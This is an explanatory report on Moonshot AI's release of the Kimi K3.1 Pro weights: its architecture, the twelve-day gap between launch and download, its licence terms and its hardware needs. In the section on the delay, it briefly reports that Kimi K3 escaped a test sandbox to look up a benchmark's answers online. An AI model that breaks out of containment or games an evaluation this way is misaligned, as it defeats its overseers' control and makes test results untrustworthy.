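# The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face, November 2026

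## What Moonshot released and the terms needed to follow it

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the model's weights for anyone to download on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The model had already been running in Moonshot's apps and API for twelve days. Moonshot wrote its own licence for the weights, under which some companies with revenue above a set threshold need a separate contract.

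### Weights, hosted models and open source

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. People usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A comparatively short program runs the tokens through the weights and produces a probability for each possible next token, so anyone who has the weights and that program has the model.

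Most users rely on a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers and offers through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), usually for a price per token. The company sees every request, can filter it, and can change the model or switch it off. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model. A bank can then run the model on its own machines without sending documents to an outside company, and a researcher can examine it or train it further. The publisher cannot take back the downloaded copies. Moonshot offers K3.1 Pro both ways, as downloadable weights and as a hosted model that customers pay to use.

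"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open-source", though news reports often use the terms interchangeably. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT之家, uses both in its headline, which says that Moonshot released "open weights" and that K3.1 Pro took first place among "open-source models" on the Agent Arena leaderboard. Open-source software comes with its source code, the readable text programmers use to build and change a program, and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Weights are a poor match for source code because people didn't write them and can't read them. The training data and training code would be a closer equivalent, since someone with enough computers could use them to make the weights again. Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro "open-weight", and the revenue threshold alone would keep the licence outside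 the usual definition of open source.

### Total parameters, active parameters and quantization

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture of experts. A language model consists of layers, which each token passes through in order. In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters in every layer. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token only through the highest-scoring ones. Training determines what each expert handles, which seldom corresponds to a human subject such as law or chemistry.

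The detailed figures come from the model card of Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 per token, plus 2 shared experts that every token uses. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running large models, only the first layer is dense, which leaves 92 with experts. The experts work on a compressed form of each token's data, 3,584 numbers wide, and have an inner width of 3,072. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, it holds about 33 million weights, and the 896 experts in each of the 92 layers hold about 2.72 trillion in total. These experts therefore make up nearly the whole model, but each token uses fewer than 2% of them. The 16 selected in each layer account for roughly 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The rest are in parts that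 every token uses, such as the attention layers.

The computing needed for each token depends on the number of active parameters, so K3.1 Pro does far less arithmetic than a dense model of 2.8 trillion parameters would. The memory it needs depends on the total, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The router selects experts separately for each token, so a long answer uses many more experts than any single token does. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the 104 billion as the number activated "per inference", which could wrongly suggest that one request involves only that part of the model.

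Quantization reduces the space by storing each weight in fewer bits. The model takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, but only about 1.4 at 4 bits. This introduces rounding errors, which can make the answers worse. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate the rounding by accounting for 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training, onwards. Quantizing further does more harm. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running that model on one's own hardware, offers a version cut from 1.56 terabytes to 861 gigabytes with about 90% "top-1 accuracy", and another of 594 gigabytes with about 79%. This presumably measures how often the smaller version's most likely next token matches the original's, in which case the 594-gigabyte version differs from the original at about one token in five.

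K3.1 Pro takes text and images as input and produces text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is about 1 million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. That is enough for a large body of code or the record of many hours of work by an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

### How Moonshot made it from Kimi K3

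Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when its weights came out in July. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter model from the year before. It also has attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the output of earlier layers. Raschka reports that they add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model, for a small but consistent gain in quality.

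Developers train such models in stages. In pre-training, the broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then prepares it for specific tasks, now largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more computing. The reinforcement learning was "joint", covering hundreds of domains together, with particular attention to coding, 3D modelling, financial research and long agent tasks. 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) likewise stresses that the parameter count stayed the same and that Moonshot did not repeat the pre-training.

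K3.1 Pro is more than K3 with additional reinforcement learning. 박정환 (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a close reading of the launch post, published on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, that Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot must therefore have gone back to some point before K3's post-training, or at least repeated part of mid-training. The new attention layers also suggest this, since they would have needed training before the model could use them well.

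The clearest evidence of what the extra training achieved comes from tests that Moonshot ran on both models. In 박정환's table of these results, the score for financial research rises from 58.8 to 70.4 and the one for long coding tasks from 55.95 to 61.2. On a test of business operations it goes from 8.9 to 37.0. The share of false claims on a hallucination test falls from 23.4% to 8.3%. These are Moonshot's internal benchmarks, and nobody outside the company can rerun them. An outside measure does agree on the direction: 虎嗅 puts K3.1 Pro at about 55 on the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against about 44 for K3. (Readers may also come across a score of 57.1 for K3. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* took that from version 4.1 of the index, and it evidently does not belong on the same scale.)

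K3.1 Pro remains weak at answering hard questions from its own knowledge. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, Moonshot reports scores of 39.4 for K3.1 Pro and 65.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What sparse attention saves

The other large change is to attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Full attention compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work (*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*). *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026), from another Chinese developer, treats this growth as the main obstacle to models that work over hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens.

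K3 already avoided most of this computation. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the full comparison with a running summary of the text so far. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that this summary has a fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. A fixed-size summary inevitably loses detail, so K3 also has a layer of full attention after every three of these layers, 24 in all.

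K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 summary layers and changes the other 24. Raschka's count shows that Moonshot replaced all of the full-attention layers, though 问舟 writes that it replaced "some" of them. The new layers use a gated form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, named after the Chinese company that developed it. In the gated form, a further learned factor controls how much of the layer's output passes on. For each token, a small trained component called the indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer compares the token only with those.

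The saving grows with the length of the text. There is none at 2,048 tokens or fewer, because the sparse layer can select them all. For the last token in a full context of 1,048,576 tokens, a full-attention layer would make about a million comparisons, while a sparse layer makes 2,048, or 512 times fewer. Over the whole text, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 256, because early tokens have few tokens before them.

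The total computation needed to run the model falls by much less, because the indexer has to find the 2,048 positions, and the experts and summary layers need as much computation as before. Raschka notes that a position passed over for one token stays available for the next, so the software still has to keep the data for the entire text in memory. Sparse attention avoids reading and processing all that data at every step, which makes long agent sessions and large documents cheaper to process. It does not make the download smaller. It also adds a risk that the indexer will miss a relevant sentence, in which case the layer processes that token without it, and only the summary layers keep some trace of it.

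### What the repository holds and what it lacks

A Hugging Face repository is a folder of files with a public front page. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows weights in Safetensors, a format that stores numbers and their labels but no executable code. The page is also tagged "compressed-tensors", which refers to a way of storing quantized weights. A configuration file records the model's dimensions and settings, including the limit of 2,048 positions. The model card is the documentation, and the licence is named "kimi-k3.1-pro".

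The repository also contains custom code. Transformers, Hugging Face's general library for running models, needs code for any architecture it does not already include, and Moonshot supplies that code in files alongside the weights. The loading example on the page sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, which lets the library run those files. Anyone who follows the example therefore runs Moonshot's code on their own machine.

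The front page does not point to any training data or training code, and the launch post promised only "the full model weights". There also seems to be no technical report specific to K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) cautioned in October that the announcement was a launch post and should be read as one, and 박정환 found no specifics in it about how Moonshot had changed its training system. The release of the weights does not appear to have supplied this information. Raschka could draw on a technical report for K3, but his November comparison relies on the model card, the configuration and the release notes.

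K3's report is still the best public account of the design the two models share, but it too leaves out a good deal. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used for the main pre-training, the number of training tokens, or the hours of computing.

With these files, users can run K3.1 Pro, adapt it, compress it further and measure how it behaves. They cannot recreate it from scratch or search its training data for benchmark questions. They also cannot inspect the data to confirm that Moonshot removed the cybersecurity material it reports removing, so they have to test what the finished model can do.

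## From hosted service to public download in twelve days

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 as a hosted model only. It promised to release the weights by 4 November and uploaded them on that date. It had released Kimi K3 in much the same way in July, so the delay between launch and download looks like its usual practice.

### Traces of the model before launch

People watching Moonshot's public systems knew about a month ahead that a new model was coming. TechNode's *Kimi K3.1 identifier reportedly surfaces in Moonshot API registry* (2026) described the first trace on 29 September. Developers had found the name "kimi-k3-1" in the API's list of models, next to a preview that mentioned a context window of up to 1 million tokens. 字母榜's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026), published hours before the launch, gives the fullest account of what followed. In mid-October users found labels such as "k3d1-agent"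 and "make3d" in the code of Kimi's website. On 21 October the name "k3.1" appeared in the configuration of Kimi Code, Moonshot's coding tool, and by that evening requests for it returned an error.

The most informative trace was in SGLang's public code. 鞭牛士's *Kimi K3.1要来了！月之暗面发布预热视频* dates it to 19 October, when users noticed a change titled "Kimi-K3.1 support for the K3 chat encoder". A chat encoder turns a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens a model expects. The change showed that K3.1 would keep K3's way of splitting text into tokens and add a "medium" setting to K3's three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max). 字母榜 cautions that this was compatibility work and that nobody could tell from it how much better the new model was.

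On 22 October an anonymous model called Kibitz appeared on Arena, the site that runs the Agent Arena leaderboard. Earlier Kimi models had been tested anonymously as Kiwido, Kiwire and Kivine, so the name suggested another Kimi model. An account that tracks new models then asked Kibitz to repeat 11 strings that have a special function in Moonshot's models. Kibitz got them wrong in two rounds, much as other Kimi models did, while models from seven other laboratories repeated them correctly. This is good evidence that Kibitz came from Moonshot, but weaker evidence that it was K3.1 Pro.

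### Launch and upload

On 23 October Moonshot AI posted a 24-second video showing "Kimi K3.1" on the screen of an old computer. Within hours, it launched the model on Kimi.ai, Kimi Work, Kimi Code and the API. Moonshot said, "The full model weights will be released by Nov 4."

For the next twelve days, people could use K3.1 Pro but not download it. Outside testers could still evaluate it by sending questions to the API and scoring the replies. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported on 24 October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth overall on its composite index. The weights went up on Hugging Face on 4 November. By the next day, TechNode reported, Huawei had announced support for running the model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

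Chinese reports date both events a day later. 问舟, for example, dates the launch to 24 October and the upload to 5 November. Beijing is eight hours ahead of Universal Time, and both events evidently happened after midnight there. The interval is twelve days on either calendar, but comparing the Beijing upload date with the deadline in Moonshot's English-language post would wrongly suggest that the company was a day late.

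On 23 October, Moonshot launched a second version, K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which costs twice as much through the API and produces text two to three times faster. It does not seem to have published this version separately. The Hugging Face repository is named Kimi-K3.1-Pro, and its front page does not mention Highspeed. The two versions may share one set of weights, with Highspeed running on a faster hardware and software setup. That would fit Moonshot's claim, reported by Franzen, that they are equally intelligent. If so, people who download the model have the same weights as Highspeed but need their own faster setup to match its speed.

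### What changed since Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 through its apps and API on 16 July, promised to release the weights by 27 July, and uploaded them on the evening of the 27th (许, 2026, *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*).

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Launch as a hosted model | 16 July | 23 October |
| Deadline for the weights | 27 July | 4 November |
| Weights on Hugging Face | 27 July | 4 November |
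| Interval | 11 days | 12 days |
| API price per million tokens (input / output) | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |

The timing hardly changed, but the material released with the weights did. In July, Moonshot also published a 47-page technical report and some of the software it had used to build K3. MoonEP manages traffic between machines training a mixture-of-experts model. AgentENV runs sandboxes, which are isolated temporary computers where agents practise tasks. Moonshot released both under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

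The report told outsiders things about the training that they could not have learned from the weights. 许 highlights that Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes while training and testing K3, and that a sandbox could spend up to 98% of its life waiting for the model's next instruction. AgentENV therefore freezes a waiting sandbox to free its memory, and can restore it in as little as 49 milliseconds. The lack of such a report for K3.1 Pro matters because the new model's improvement comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which is the part of the process that is hardest to learn about from the weights.

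### What the delay does for each party

Moonshot attached no reason to the date in its October announcement. Explanations for the gap are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

The commercial one is the most obvious. Until the upload, anyone who wants the model has to get it from Moonshot, at Moonshot's price. The blog Interconnected observed in July that K3 had "debuted exclusively" on the company's platform, and described the bind that Chinese developers are in. Free weights bring attention and users, but other companies can then earn money by hosting the model. Moonshot has tried the alternative. Its first Kimi model was closed, drew little interest, and led the company to open the later ones. A short period of exclusive sale keeps most of the attention and recovers some of the income. (Interconnected was writing about K3's licence and did not discuss the delay as such,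 so this last step is an extension of its argument.)

Twelve days of exclusivity probably earns Moonshot some income, though it is hard to say how much. It is unlikely to be worth as much to Moonshot as it would be to a company with spare computing power. Moonshot is short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups during the rush after K3's launch, and a company that is turning customers away gains little from being the only seller. The upload also does not end Moonshot's income from other hosts, because the licence requires many of them to reach a separate agreement with it.

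The benefit to hosting companies is better documented, at least for K3. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes how the company, which received the weights early, prepared to host the model. Its engineers had to reserve suitable NVIDIA machines, load more than 1.4 terabytes of weights, and get the model working on unfinished versions of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used program for running models. vLLM (2026) published a preview of its K3 support on 22 July, five days before the weights came out. SGLang had its own support ready on release day, after working with Moonshot and NVIDIA. Its developers wrote that K3's design broke with convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". A serving stack is the software that runs a model for many users at once.

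Hosts without early access benefited too. Umans served K3 on the day of the upload without any partnership with Moonshot. Its account, *Kimi K3 from day zero*, credits the open weights, the company's own running systems, and the K3 support that SGLang and vLLM released that day. The delay helped Umans indirectly by giving free software developers time to finish. However, SGLang's documentation for K3 marked most of its recommended setups as still awaiting final verification and warned users to measure accuracy again before relying on any of them.

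K3.1 Pro should have needed less of this work because it has K3's size and nearly all of its structure, and the October change to SGLang reused K3's chat encoder. The sparse attention layers were new and needed support. Still, the interval was a day longer than in July, which suggests that engineering alone did not determine its length.

The delay also leaves time for testing before the weights are released, which can't be undone, but little suggests that this was its main purpose. Moonshot announced the deadline on launch day, before any outside results could influence the decision. The precaution it described, removing hacking-related material from the training data, had to come before the launch. For K3, eleven days was also too short to reveal every problem. Its weights had been public since July when, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut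 its hacking skills*, K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Calling a model open-weight before anyone can download it

On 23 October Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro as its "most capable 3T-class open-weight model to date", although the weights were not yet public. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had likewise used "open-weight" in its headline, but explained further down that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run that model themselves.

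The twelve-day gap does not affect an ordinary ranking, which measures how well a model answers, because hosted models can be measured too. But first place among open-weight models also implies that readers can download the model. Someone choosing a model for a hospital's own servers on 24 October could not have used K3.1 Pro, whatever its score. Results from before the upload describe the model on Moonshot's servers, and nobody else could check that the files would behave the same way until the weights were released.

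Testers and journalists have been inconsistent about whether they treat a model as open-weight before its weights are available. On 17 July, ten days before K3's weights were available, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared its cost per task with that of its "open weights peers". K3 cost $0.94, GLM-5.2 $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. K3's figure was based on the price set by its only seller. Artificial Analysis again published results from the hosted model well before the upload of K3.1 Pro's weights. Franzen reported these results accurately, writing that K3.1 Pro already had the scores and would "almost certainly" become the top open-weight model when Moonshot released the weights.

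Moonshot kept both promises, so the early label did little lasting harm in its case. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview three days after K3's launch and promised to open the 2.4-trillion-parameter model's weights. That day, two of the largest models described as open, or soon to be open, were unavailable for download. Alibaba's was also an early version, so the weights it eventually released might differ from the model people had tried. If leaderboards list models as open based on promises, a developer can get publicity for openness before deciding whether to release the weights.

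Reference pages still confuse the hosted model's release date with that of the weights. NVIDIA's model card for K3 lists 16 July as its release date on Hugging Face, eleven days before the weights were available there. Artificial Analysis's profile of K3 also gives 16 July as the release date, which is correct for the hosted model. Anyone using such dates to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones will understate the gap by eleven days.

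### How to tell whether a promised release is complete

- Open the file list in the developer's own repository and look for the weights themselves. K3 came as 96 weight files totalling about 1.56 terabytes, so a page with a description and a few small files is only a placeholder.
- Take the date from the repository's history of uploads. Other companies' pages may repeat the launch date, and software can mention a repository before it exists: SGLang's October code referred to "moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1", which is not the name Moonshot finally used.
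- Compare the exact name with the model that testers measured. A preview, a smaller relative or a faster variant may be a different set of weights.
- Find the licence. Being able to download a file does not settle what one may do with it.
- Look for a user with no early access who has loaded the public files and obtained sensible answers, as Umans did with K3.
- Go back to the wording of the promise. Moonshot promised the full weights of K3.1 Pro, so the absence of a technical report is a loss to researchers but not a broken commitment.

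## What the licence allows and who needs a separate contract

Most people who download K3.1 Pro can use it, commercially or not, without paying Moonshot or asking its permission. The main exception is that a company that sells access to AI models first needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months.

Moonshot AI lists K3.1 Pro's licence under a different name from the Kimi K3 License, which came with the July model. Both contain the revenue condition, and no difference in substance has come to light, but the wording may not be identical. The quotations below are from the K3 licence, so anyone relying on a particular clause should check it against the licence file in the K3.1 Pro repository.

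### The terms, clause by clause

The K3 licence builds on the MIT License, whose broad permission depends only on keeping the copyright notice. Moonshot AI extends the permission to weights, configuration files, code and documentation. People may run, copy, change, fine-tune, publish and sell all of these free of charge. (The list includes training code, but permission to use training code does not oblige Moonshot to publish any.)

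The licence requires everyone to keep the notice in copies and comply with applicable law. It has no list of forbidden uses and doesn't ban training a rival model on K3's answers. People who use Kimi models through a host may have less freedom. Databricks, an American data and AI company, offers the models on terms that forbid customers from using them or their output to build a competing product or model.

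The most disputed condition covers what the licence calls Model as a Service. This means giving a third party access to a language model's inference (running it to get answers) or fine-tuning, in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Ordinary API sales fit the definition because a developer who buys access decides what to send and usually adjusts settings such as the maximum answer length. A service that lets customers train their own version of a model on data they upload also fits.

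The definition excludes finished products in which the model works only inside particular features or a "harness", the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. It also excludes companies that only pass requests on to a model hosted by someone else, which appears to describe OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many hosts through one account.

A company in the Model as a Service business needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. All revenue seems to count, whether or not it comes from Kimi. Profit is irrelevant, so a host with $21 million in revenue and $25 million in costs would still need the agreement.

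This clause applies if the company or an affiliate sells access to any language model, not just Kimi, and it then covers use of K3 "for any commercial purpose". For example, a large cloud company that sells access to other developers' models seems to need an agreement to put K3 in a shopping assistant, even though the assistant alone would not count as Model as a Service. A retailer of the same size that doesn't sell access to models could build the same assistant without one.

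A commercial product or service that uses K3 must prominently display "Kimi K3" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This $20 million threshold applies to one product's revenue in a month, equivalent to $240 million a year, while the $20 million threshold in the contract condition applies to the whole corporate group's revenue over 12 months.

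K3.1 Pro's licence probably requires large products to display a specified name, since K2's and K3's both do. The name may well have changed, so a company with a product that large should check the exact wording.

The contract and display conditions do not apply to internal use, which the licence defines as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. Customers of Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners" are also exempt. An app with 200 million users can therefore leave out the name if it buys access from a certified host, but must show it if it runs the downloaded weights itself. This gives the model's largest users a small reason to buy access instead of downloading the weights.

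Moonshot provides the model "as is", without any warranty, and the disclaimer also covers the model's output. If a wrong answer causes a loss, or someone says the weights infringe their rights, the licence is meant to leave the user with no claim against Moonshot.

The licence is only about a page long and does not define "affiliate", "third party" or "revenue", name the certified partners, or specify which country's law applies. It contains no express patent licence and no procedure for ending the licence or correcting a breach. It sets no price for the separate agreement and does not oblige Moonshot to offer such an agreement. It gives an email address for questions, which a company near one of the thresholds would benefit from using.

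### From K2's licence to K3's

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a much more permissive licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*, an entry in a public catalogue of software licences, reproduces the text, which adds one paragraph to the ordinary MIT terms. That paragraph required products to display "Kimi K2" if they passed the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A cloud company of any size could sell access to K2 without an agreement, and at most had to show the name.

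Moonshot introduced the separate agreement in the K3 licence of July 2026. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compares that licence with its predecessor and points out that Moonshot no longer calls its licence "modified MIT". Interconnected also identifies the requirement for hosts to make a deal as new, and the display condition as carried over from earlier models.

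K3's licence is looser than K2's in one respect. K2's licence required any large enough product to display the model's name, no matter whose servers ran the model. K3's licence exempts customers of Moonshot and its approved partners, but it also requires most large hosts to seek approval.

The new terms came with K3, and K2 remains under its earlier terms, so a large host that doesn't want to negotiate can still offer K2.

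### Five cases

These verdicts apply the K3 wording, and hold for K3.1 Pro as far as its licence follows the same text.

**A hospital that runs the model internally** needs no contract, however large its revenue, because it does not sell access to the model and internal use is exempt anyway. The exemption is less certain when the model's output leaves the hospital. If the model drafts discharge letters, the patients who receive them are presumably third parties, and the hospital may lose the exemption. It would still need no contract, because sending letters is not Model as a Service. But the display condition might apply, since a big hospital can easily take in more than $20 million a month. It is unclear what would count as the "user interface" of a discharge letter. A chatbot in an online patient portal is a more obvious place for the label.

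**A start-up that builds the model into its app** usually needs no contract either. An accounting app with a button that explains an invoice uses the model inside a specific feature, which the definition of Model as a Service excludes. A general chat app is harder to classify. Its users have considerable control over the input because they can type whatever they like, and the model is hardly confined to one feature if chatting is all the app does. The reference to harnesses suggests that Moonshot meant to allow such products without a separate contract.

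The start-up can ignore this question while its revenue, including any affiliates' revenue, is below $20 million. It should settle the question with Moonshot before passing that figure, and certainly before adding an API for outside developers. Selling API access would put the company in the Model as a Service business, and the contract condition would then cover its app as well.

A cloud company with $25 million in revenue needs a contract before it starts selling API access to Kimi, even if it expects Kimi to bring in only $100,000 a year. Because the licence refers to revenue in "any consecutive 12 months", a company that took in $25 million in its best year and now takes in $15 million may also need one. The licence has no grace period for a host that passes the threshold while already selling access, so a growing host has reason to approach Moonshot early.

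The company could instead forward its customers' requests to a certified host, or rent out bare machines on which customers install the model themselves. The customer would then run the inference, so the cloud company would probably not be providing Model as a Service, though offering a ready-made installation that it maintains would make that less clear. Its own engineers can use K3 under the internal-use exemption, at least for work that stays inside the company. Code that K3 writes and the company ships to customers is arguably an output available to third parties.

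A host with $3 million in revenue needs a separate contract if its parent has $500 million, because Moonshot's licence adds affiliates' revenue to the host's own. A wholly owned subsidiary is an affiliate on any ordinary reading. The licence does not settle whether a large company that holds only 20% or 30% of the host's shares is also an affiliate. Commercial contracts commonly define affiliates by control, often meaning more than half of the votes, and under that definition the minority shareholder's revenue would not count.

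If one small subsidiary in a group sells access to models, its sister companies become affiliates of a Model as a Service business, so they too would need an agreement before using K3 commercially, except for internal use. A large group should therefore check what all its subsidiaries sell before any of them puts the model in a product.

A firm that sells API access to a fine-tuned version of the model needs an agreement only if its group's revenue is above $20 million. The contract condition covers "derivative works" as well as the original model, so fine-tuning does not avoid it.

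A company that sells its fine-tuned weights as a file seems to need no contract, provided that it has no Model as a Service business elsewhere in its group. The licence allows people to sell copies, and handing over a file does not give the buyer access to inference on the seller's machines. A large host that bought the file would probably need its own agreement, since every copy must include the copyright and permission notices. The licence also permits sublicensing without spelling out that a sublicence must contain the same conditions, but a host that relied on this gap would be taking a considerable legal risk.

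Distillation, which here means training a different model on K3's answers, may not produce a derivative work, because the new model need not contain any of K3's weights. How far copyright protects model weights is also unsettled.

### Whether the licence is open source

The licence is not open source by the usual standard, the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for software licences that the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. The requirement that some users get a separate contract conflicts with three of the criteria.

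Moonshot's terms conflict most clearly with the definition's criterion on how rights pass from one person to the next. Everyone who receives the program must get the same rights without agreeing to an additional licence, but a large host has to agree to one. The definition also forbids discrimination against persons or groups, while Moonshot's terms treat companies differently according to their revenue. Nor may a licence discriminate against fields of endeavour, and the definition gives business as an example of a field that can't be excluded. Moonshot restricts the business of selling access to models.

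The licence does better on other criteria. It allows modified versions and lets people pass on copies for free or for money, which covers most of what the definition requires on redistribution. K3's display condition would be harder to judge on its own. The Initiative has approved a licence that requires on-screen credit, the Common Public Attribution License, but that requirement applies regardless of the size of the user's business. K2's licence was much closer to open source than K3's because it added only a display condition to the MIT terms.

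A more permissive licence alone would not have made K3.1 Pro open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI, published in 2024, also requires developers to release the code used to train the model and detailed information about the training data.

Willison credits Moonshot AI with consistently writing "open weight" and not describing the K3 licence as open source. Some users object even to "open weight". One wrote on the K3 repository's discussion page that the model was "not even open weights" because large companies need permission to serve it. This stretches the term, which refers to whether people can download the weights, not what they may do with them.

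The label affects whether a company's lawyers need to review the licence. Many companies keep a list of approved open-source licences, and staff can use software under any of them without a new review. A custom licence with undefined terms has to go to a lawyer, even if the company turns out not to need a separate contract.

### Whether the threshold catches almost everyone

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. That seems right for the companies most customers would consider. Twenty million dollars a year is about $55,000 a day across all of a company's products, which is small for a cloud business. Meta's licences for its Llama models also require some companies to request a separate licence, but only those with more than 700 million monthly active users, which very few companies have.

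Some companies can use the model without Moonshot's permission. A bank or manufacturer with billions in revenue can run it internally or build it into a product, as long as no company in its group sells access to models. A user on the Moonshot AI discussion page argued that no company with revenue below $20 million could run K3, because the hardware costs around $1 million. But a company with $10 million in revenue might well spend that much on hardware, or rent it, and small hosts exist, presumably including Umans.

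The threshold still matters to people who will never host the model themselves. Outlook Business, an Indian business magazine, reports that analysts expect the cost to keep all but a few users from running a model this large on their own infrastructure. Most customers who want an alternative to Moonshot's service will therefore get the model from a cloud company, and most of those companies will need an agreement.

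A revenue share could keep prices up. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven hosts offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. The user who complained about the threshold blamed the licence for the lack of price competition. Matching prices on the first day are weak evidence, since new hosts often copy the developer's price and every host has to pay for similar machines. But a revenue share would push prices up. If serving a certain amount of text costs a host $7, the host breaks even at a price of $7 without a revenue share. If it has to give Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it must charge $10 to keep $7, which raises its break-even price by about 43%.

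### The case for charging hosts

Interconnected finds it understandable that Moonshot wants to recover some of its costs from hosts, since training a model like K3 is expensive and the company plans to go public. Moonshot is also short of computing power, so it needs other hosts to meet demand, and a revenue share lets it earn something from the customers it sends to them. Users on the discussion page argued more simply that the model is free for personal use and that very large companies that profit from serving it can afford to pay.

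This is a good argument for charging hosts, since the alternative might be a model that nobody outside Moonshot can download, but it is a less convincing defence of the licence's wording. Moonshot could have based the threshold on the revenue a host earns from Kimi, which would have exempted the cloud company with $25 million in sales but only a few thousand dollars from this model. It could also have published a standard price. Instead, a host can learn the price only by negotiating with Moonshot, which sells the same service and is free to refuse.

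Interconnected points out that the contract also poses a risk to Moonshot, because a government can ban a business agreement more easily than a download.

### What Moonshot has asked for

The Reuters report *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, published on 26 August 2026, cited three people familiar with the talks, which would let the American companies host K3. According to the summary in Outlook Business, Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on their clouds, in line with what it had offered other major customers. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had yet to agree on the revenue split, access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold.

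The auditing problem follows from the release of the weights. Moonshot can count every token customers use through its API, but when Amazon runs a downloaded copy, Moonshot has to trust Amazon's figures or obtain the right to check them. Amazon's customers may not want a Chinese supplier to have access to their usage records.

No agreement with any of the three had become public by early December. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed similar agreements with smaller cloud platforms. One partner is Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company that announced a revenue-sharing deal in July without disclosing the terms.

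Databricks is harder to classify. It calls the Kimi models Moonshot's "proprietary models" and offers them as part of its own service. A company of its size would need an agreement to host K3, so it presumably has one. Its customer terms do not mention a revenue share, but such terms would not normally reveal what Databricks pays.

The reported deals and negotiations concern K3. The parties have not published their contracts, so it is unclear whether they extend to K3.1 Pro. A host with an agreement should check that it names K3.1 Pro or covers later versions before moving customers to the new model.

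## How much storage and memory the model needs

The K3.1 Pro weights are about 1.56 terabytes (TB) to download. Running the model at a useful speed requires more than that in fast memory. One server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips has enough, but older types of server have to be combined in groups of two to four. News reports often give the model's size as 1.4 TB, which is calculated correctly but is too low to use for planning.

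### From 1.4 to 1.56 terabytes

The 1.4 TB figure is 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte (4 bits) each. 问舟 published both it and the 16-bit figure, 5.6 TB, on the day the weights came out. In the summary above that article, the lower figure became the minimum storage for running the model locally.

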